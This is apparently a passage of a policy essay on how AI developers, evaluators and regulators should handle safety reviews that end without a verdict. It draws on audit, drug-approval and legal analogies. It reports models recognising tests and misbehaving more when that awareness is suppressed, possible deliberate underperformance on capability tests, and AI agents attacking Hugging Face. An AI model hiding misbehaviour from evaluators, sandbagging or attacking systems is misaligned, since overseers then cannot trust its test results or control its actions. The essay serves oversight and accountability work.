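The criticism is more convincing for Apollo's missing verdict, which had no visible effect on the release. Anthropic could reply that it had enough evidence of its own, but Apollo abstained because the model often recognised tests, and this also weakened Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic examined the problem by suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better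 than it was.

Before Apollo started, Anthropic could have decided what it would do if Apollo abstained. It might have planned to give Apollo another month, or to release the model with closer monitoring. METR later recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all. Anthropic could have made that a condition of release without delaying the launch for long.

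### Why Apollo reported on Muse Spark

Three months later, Apollo published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, even though its tests were apparently less trustworthy. *Scheming research* lists the result under 26 May 2026 and reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. At first sight, this makes Apollo's earlier decision not to assess Opus 4.6 hard to understand.

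The two decisions are consistent if they concern different claims. Evaluation awareness makes it difficult to conclude that a model is well aligned, but it does not prevent an evaluator from reporting that awareness is high. Apollo's published summary does not certify that Muse Spark is safe. An evaluator could also fail a model with high evaluation awareness, because misbehaviour still counts against it. More time or better access may have helped Apollo with Muse Spark, but the summary mentions neither.

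Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a follow-up in which the company found that evaluation awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta says none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. This result is more useful than a count of how often the model mentions tests, but Meta made the measurement itself.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing organisation AVERI, advises evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness affects every test in which they see only a model's inputs and outputs. It describes an experiment in which researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Instead of abstaining, an evaluator who can edit a model's reasoning in this way can estimate how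 much a test understates the problem. Apollo Research has also proposed that outsiders examine how a company trained its model, since testing only the finished version may not reveal whether the model is scheming.

The missing evidence on Opus 4.6 could still be collected after its release. UK AISI later included the model in an improved set of tests for sabotage of safety research. A company should reopen its record when such results appear, even if the model is already on sale.

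### When doubt brought restrictions

Developers have sometimes responded to an unresolved claim by treating the model as dangerous:

| Model | What the developer could not rule out | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A need for ASL-3 safeguards against biological and similar weapons | Released the model with those safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice causing severe biological harm | Rated it "High" and activated the matching safeguards |
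| Muse Spark, April 2026 | A material contribution to chemical or biological threats | Rated it "high risk" and made release conditional on tested safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" cyber capability | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |

OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra within a month. Reuters reported the company's statement and the pause on 7 August, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, but it restricted the model's release rather than blocking it permanently. Two days later it began to release Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in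 July, so doubt about Astra was probably not the only reason for the company's caution.

In the three biology cases, restriction caused relatively little disruption, because a filter on dangerous topics hardly affects a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet. A model that may be hiding its goals is harder to restrict, because it could misbehave in almost any task. Effective limits might have to cover the programming work that customers pay most for, so a developer has a stronger incentive to decide that its existing evidence is good enough.

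The effect of a missing verdict also depends on whether a rule covers it. The companies in the table applied safeguards that their own frameworks linked to a level of danger, but Apollo's abstention had no such link. An outside evaluator's refusal to endorse a model restricts the model only if the developer or a regulator has agreed in advance that it will.

### What safety frameworks require

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied when Opus 4.6 came out had the clearest rule on inconclusive evidence. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the company and explains its decision on Opus 4. Anthropic judged that it had shown Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, while critics thought a survey could not show this. A burden of proof therefore does little to resolve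 a dispute if the party that bears it also decides whether it has been met.

Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the release. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that it dropped the promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its rivals' progress can now affect whether it pauses when it cannot establish safety.

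The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets an internal advisory group call for further research if it needs more evidence about a threshold. OpenAI has also applied the "High" rating as a precaution, as it did for ChatGPT agent. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets an alert threshold meant to warn the company when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. This leaves time to prepare safeguards if the tests work, but a model that deliberately did badly on them might never trigger the alert.

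The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a similar margin. As Apollo and AVERI explain, Measure 4.1 requires companies that follow the Code to account for the limits and uncertainties of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the next measure, they may proceed only if they have determined that the risk is acceptable. After an inconclusive evaluation, a company may still proceed if other evidence supports that conclusion, but it cannot treat the lack of a result as a reason to proceed.

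A safety margin is hard to enforce unless the company fixes its size before testing. The engineer's record sets the margin in advance for the pathogen claim by limiting the ratio of success rates to 1.5. A company that promised only to "take uncertainty into account" could choose a margin that its model met after seeing the results.

### Whether uncertainty could veto every release

The strongest objection to a precautionary default is that nobody can prove a model completely safe. A reviewer can always ask for one more test, and each new model raises the same questions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle would forbid every option, because inaction also carries risks. Blocking a model might delay a medical discovery or leave defenders without a tool that attackers already have.

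This objection applies to a rule that requires certainty, but not to one that sets an achievable standard. In the pathogen example, the executive can release the model openly if the claim is 91% likely to be true, and with a good filter he can release it on much weaker evidence. The engineer has to state in advance what evidence would satisfy her. If the safety team then supplies it, she can ask for more only if she points to something new, such as a sign that the model recognised the trial as a test.

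A time limit can also stop a review from dragging on, but much depends on what happens when it expires. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the period. She had to keep acting to prevent a sale, and a reviewer who did nothing could have let the drug through. Reports from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects arrived before the company could get approval. In 1962, Congress changed the rule so that a drug could not go on sale until the agency approved it.

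An indefinite block lets reviewers stop a release by never finishing their work. A time limit that forces a decision is better. When it expires, the executive has to extend the block, restrict the model or release it, and sign a statement of the reasons, so reviewers can't stop a release just by stalling. The block stays in place until the executive signs.

Conditional release has the opposite weakness, because once customers depend on a model, the company has less reason to pay for the missing trial and more to lose by withdrawing the product. The permission should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the company has met the conditions. It should also begin with few users, because an early release without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If 10,000 people use the model and none causes a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95%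 confidence. Among ten million similar users, that would mean up to 3,000 incidents. This calculation assumes that the company would notice every incident and that later users resemble the first ones. The second assumption may not hold, since someone planning an attack has good reason to wait until the early release is over.

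## Who answers for a withheld verdict

Suppose the executive releases version 4.2 while the pathogen claim is unresolved, and the model later helps someone cause an outbreak. The safety team can point out that it submitted the claim for review. The engineer and the virologist can say they never approved it, and the executive can say that neither of them warned that the model was dangerous. They would all be right, so nobody is answerable unless the company assigned the duties beforehand.

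### Dividing the duties

Each party should have the duty that it is best placed to carry out:

- The claimant owes evidence. The safety team must supply what the reviewers ask for or explain in writing why it will not. If the engineer abstains because the logs never arrived, the team answers for the gap.
- The supervisor owes a proper attempt and her reasons for declining. She answers for overlooking something in the file, or for declining a claim that the file settled. If her reasons were sound, she does not answer for what the company does with the model afterwards.
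- The decision-maker owns the choice to proceed. The executive cannot pass that choice back to the reviewers, because they told him that they did not know.

The executive can evade his duty more easily than the others involved, so the statement he signs when he releases a model should name any unresolved claim. Signing may help, since Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. An executive under commercial pressure may respond differently.

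### How responsibility gets lost

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one way the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

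One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The person in the crumple zone may be partly to blame. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and the company's weak safety practices. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

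The engineer would be in a similar position if she signed the pathogen claim after a week with an incomplete file. Declining to sign protects her, but does not by itself make anyone else responsible. When so many people contribute to an organisation's decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

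Philosophers also worry about responsibility gaps that the technology itself creates. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly answer for a learning machine whose behaviour its makers and operators could neither predict nor control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four such gaps: in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions, in accountability to the public, and in people's sense that preventing harm is their job. The fourth describes the pathogen case best, because everyone involved could assume that somebody else was guarding against the outbreak.

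Matthias's argument gives the executive a poor excuse. He may have been unable to predict what the model would do, but he chose to release it knowing that the reviewers could not rule out serious harm. Because a recorded abstention is proof of that knowledge, an executive who fears blame may prefer not to commission a review. The company should therefore treat an unreviewed claim at least as strictly as one that reviewers could not settle.

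### Whether a reviewer may refuse

In ancient Rome, a private citizen acting as judge could swear that a case was not clear to him (*non liquet*) and avoid having to decide it. The writer Aulus Gellius reports doing this in the second century. An honest man with no documents or witnesses had demanded money from a man of bad character. Gellius was unwilling to rule for either of them, so he took the oath.

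Modern courts generally do not allow a judge to withhold a verdict. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient is liable for denial of justice. The parties have nowhere else to take their dispute, and the judge can use the burden of proof to decide the case even when the facts stay uncertain.

Lawyers disagree about whether international courts have the same duty. Hersch Lauterpacht argued that international law prohibits a finding of non liquet, while Julius Stone doubted that any such rule existed. The issue arose in the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges split 7–7, and the court held by its president's casting vote that it could not "conclude definitively" whether using the weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at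 stake. Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, objecting that the court had in effect declared a non liquet. Some lawyers reply that the prohibition covers only disputes between parties, not requests for advice.

An AI reviewer is closer to an auditor, or to a court giving an advisory opinion, than to a judge in a lawsuit. She may withhold a verdict because somebody else will decide what happens to the model, but she must still examine the evidence, just as an auditor must try to obtain evidence before disclaiming an opinion. The executive is in the judge's position, because even doing nothing is a decision to leave the model on sale or off it.

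### What a disclaimer costs a listed company

An auditor's disclaimer has consequences for the company as well as for the auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to file audited accounts and does not accept accounts with a disclaimer. The company is then considered late with its annual report, which makes it harder to raise money and can lead the exchange to delist its shares. Hong Kong's exchange normally suspends trading in a company's shares when the auditor disclaims an opinion, unless the only problem is doubt about whether the company can stay in business.

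These penalties give managers a strong reason to find the missing invoices. The economist Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1981 model of disclosure. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller could prove but doesn't, sellers with good news will reveal it, and buyers can infer that silent sellers have bad news. An AI company faces the opposite incentive if a withheld verdict harms it as little as Apollo's abstention on Claude Opus 4.6 apparently harmed Anthropic.

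Milgrom's argument applies only to evidence that the company already has or can get cheaply. That would include the safety team's raw logs, but not necessarily the results of a large laboratory trial, which might cost more than the company would lose by restricting the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the international auditing standard on modified opinions, but that standard does not let an auditor conclude from missing evidence that the accounts are wrong. An AI reviewer should likewise leave the adverse inference to the decision-maker, who has to act on some estimate of the risk.

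How much a refusal should change that estimate depends on why companies refuse. Suppose the executive puts the probability that the claim is false at 20%. If teams with false claims refuse access half the time and teams with true claims refuse 10% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds by five and raises the probability to about 56%. If both kinds of team refuse equally often, perhaps because lawyers restrict access to all the logs, the probability stays at 20%.

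Severe penalties also make auditors reluctant to disclaim an opinion, and tempt companies to replace an auditor who might. US rules address these replacements by requiring a listed company to announce a change of auditor within four business days and to describe recent disagreements. AI developers could make the same disclosure when they stop using an outside evaluator.

### Who pays the evaluator

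An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access has a reason to avoid unwelcome answers. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the evaluator may still expect more work after a favourable report.

In other industries, independence rules often treat a client as a concern if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly stay below either limit. If six developers paid it equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its income.

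Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They call for research into these options rather than backing one, and want progress by the end of 2026. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, though they could also limit their losses by refusing to cover the riskiest models.

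A large experiment in India suggests that reform can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because several rules changed at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Rechecking a reading from a chimney is also much easier than rechecking a claim about an AI model's goals.

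### Declining for self-protection

An evaluator free of commercial pressure could still withhold verdicts too often, because wrongly passing a claim may end her career, while nobody is likely to remember a claim she sent to someone else.

Doctors who fear lawsuits behave in a similar way. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania during a malpractice insurance crisis, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, in some cases by avoiding risky procedures or complicated patients. Both figures are self-reported and come from an unusually tense period.

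Brundage and colleagues expect audit firms to have the same problem. An audit firm has far less money than an AI developer, so one lawsuit could ruin it, and it may reasonably turn down the most dangerous systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

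Within a company, the size of the personal penalty for declining matters. Suppose a wrong pass costs the engineer 100 in lost reputation and a wrong fail costs her 10, the same numbers as the company's own losses. Chow's rule then predicts when she will decline, if she thinks only of herself:

| Her personal cost of declining | Probabilities of falsehood at which she declines |
|---|---|
| 0 | All |
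| 1 | 0.01 to 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| 10 | None |

Escalation lowers the company's payoff by 3, so her choices match its interests only if declining lowers hers by about 3 too. A manager who never questions an abstention encourages her to decline everything, while one who treats each abstention as a failure will get a verdict on every claim. Asking her to write a page of reasons is probably about the right penalty, because it takes some effort but does her little harm when the reasons are good.

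### Pressure to give a verdict before a launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example of how a launch date can lead managers to set aside an inconclusive finding. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They had little data on how the rubber seals in the boosters would behave at that temperature. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred in private, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that at the meeting they had to prove a launch was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove it was safe.

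A reviewer faces less of this pressure if she reports to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe internal auditors who work within a company but report directly to its board. These auditors could examine release gates, escalation and the controls on overriding a decision. An auditor would not need to understand virology to check whether the executive recorded his reasons for proceeding and whether anyone had pressured the engineer to change her answer.

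Timing limits what these audits can prevent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases came roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would arrive after about three releases. Internal auditors are also employees, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge concerns about independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Auditing each withheld verdict before release would be more useful than auditing a yearly sample, and there should be few enough withheld verdicts to make this practical.

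### How companies respond to outside evaluations

Evaluators often cannot tell whether a developer acted on their work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence of whether developers had done so. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

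Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a fix counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced a repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as unresponsive. But outsiders cannot rely on repairs they have no way to confirm.

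The study covers findings of danger, not withheld verdicts. Companies probably respond to withheld verdicts even less often, because an evaluator who could not reach a conclusion has not named a flaw to fix. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding, fixing problems and following up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. A developer could, for example, have 30 days to answer each withheld verdict by supplying evidence, narrowing the claim or restricting the model.

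Somebody also has to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. To keep the industry from capturing it, its board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing.

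One proposed way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If the first auditor withheld a verdict, this would show whether another competent person could have reached one. The body should inspect abstentions as well as passes, since otherwise an auditor could avoid scrutiny by declining to give a verdict. There may be too few people for this at present. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

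### What the rules require of a reviewer who cannot conclude

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

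Neither article has a general rule for an overseer who cannot tell whether an output is correct. She may disregard it, but she has no explicit duty to do so or to record why she was unsure. Article 14 does set a default for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and it is the clearest default for a missing verdict in any of these texts. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, so if one of them cannot tell, nobody may act on it.

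Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the annual audits start in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other or tie payment to the result.

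According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and, if not, explain each deviation. That wording allows for a yes or a no, and the audit section of the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no provision for an auditor who cannot decide. It gives her access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes. She must describe the information she reviewed, but need not describe what the developer refused to show her.

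An auditor might still be able to disclaim a conclusion, because the law requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors' standards allow disclaimers. The audit section leaves open whether a developer that received a disclaimer would have met its own duty.

The Illinois audit also concerns compliance, not the truth of a safety claim. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework in releasing version 4.2 without knowing whether the model helps novices. The engrossed bill's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more for withheld verdicts. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that reported a withheld verdict as a pass would have trouble relying on that exception.

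California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent audits of AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) dates SB 813's approval to 9 September. The law sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version defined two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and one against an advanced safety standard. The second kind could come closer to testing a claim such as the engineer's.

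The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. LegiList's *AB 1405*, a summary written before the bill was enacted, lists a restriction on auditors who had worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months. These descriptions of the two California laws cover who may audit and how independent they must be, but not what an auditor should report after an inconclusive assessment. The standards the state adopts for its auditors should cover this.

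President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the committee ensures that the company fixes any issues identified.

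None of the four layers provides for an auditor who cannot tell whether the controls work. A company could argue that an unanswered question is not an "issue", and the committee would then have nothing to fix. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. But the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards, and they could agree there that a withheld verdict counts as an issue until somebody resolves it.

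### When a record can support a legal finding

After an accident, a court or regulator may need to establish who knew that a claim was unresolved and who could have stopped the release. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether such questions can be answered from an AI system's records. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events. A question can be answered only if the records identify the legal category of each event and include the relation between events on which the answer depends.

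One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene. A log may show when the system acted and that it had permission, but a reviewer can't settle this question unless the log also records whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop the action. Making the log tamper-proof would not add those missing facts.

The same problem could arise with version 4.2. Suppose the company's log contains the entries "5 March, engineer selects 'unable to determine'" and "6 March, release approved". These do not show that whoever approved the release knew about the engineer's answer. The second entry would have to name the executive, state his authority to approve the release, and link to the version of the engineer's record he had opened.

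Janssen claims only that these features are necessary, so a record that has them may still be false or incomplete. The test also excludes broad questions such as whether a system is fair or robust, so it could help show how a company handled the pathogen claim but not whether the claim was true. Janssen does not argue that the EU AI Act requires records in this form.

The central point is close to a truism, since no record can prove a fact it leaves out. The practical question is how often ordinary logs leave out the facts that matter. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log that also traces where information came from, and one that adds the legal categories. Janssen will count correct answers and "cannot determine" responses and time the experts. If the panel with plain logs does as well as the one with the fullest records,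 Janssen accepts that the test is false or trivial in this setting. The July 2026 report contains no results.

### Measures that hold abstention to account

A board committee or an outside inspector can tell whether reviewers are declining responsibly from a few figures that most companies could collect.

**The abstention rate, by reviewer and type of claim.** A single rate for each reviewer can mislead, as in this invented example:

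| Reviewer | Software claims declined | Biology claims declined | All claims declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| B | 12 of 80 (15%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Reviewer A declines more claims overall than Reviewer B, but only because most of her work is in biology. She declines a smaller share of each type of claim than Reviewer B does. Like the pass rate, the decline rate is a bad target for reviewers.

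For each escalated claim, the company should record whether the next reviewer passed it, failed it or also declined, and what new evidence he had. A high pass rate does not prove that the first reviewer was too cautious. Given the stakes in the pathogen example, she should escalate a claim even if it is 90% likely to be true. She would seem to be escalating too many claims only if fewer than about 3% of those she escalated proved false. Estimating that share takes many cases, and an expert's pass does not prove that the claim was true.

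The average time to resolution leaves out claims that nobody has resolved. If four of ten claims closed after two weeks and the other six are still open after 30, the average is two weeks. The company should report the share of claims still open after one, three and six months. It should separately count claims that the safety team withdrew or narrowed, because the original question may still have no answer.

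Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access. A company could publish how many requests for evidence its reviewers made, how many it refused and on what grounds. If trade secrets prevent it from naming an item, it can still give the number of refusals and the claims they affected.

The board should see how many models the company released with unresolved claims, who approved each release, and whether that person imposed any restrictions. If one executive has approved ten such releases without restrictions, the reviewers' abstentions are having no effect on his decisions.
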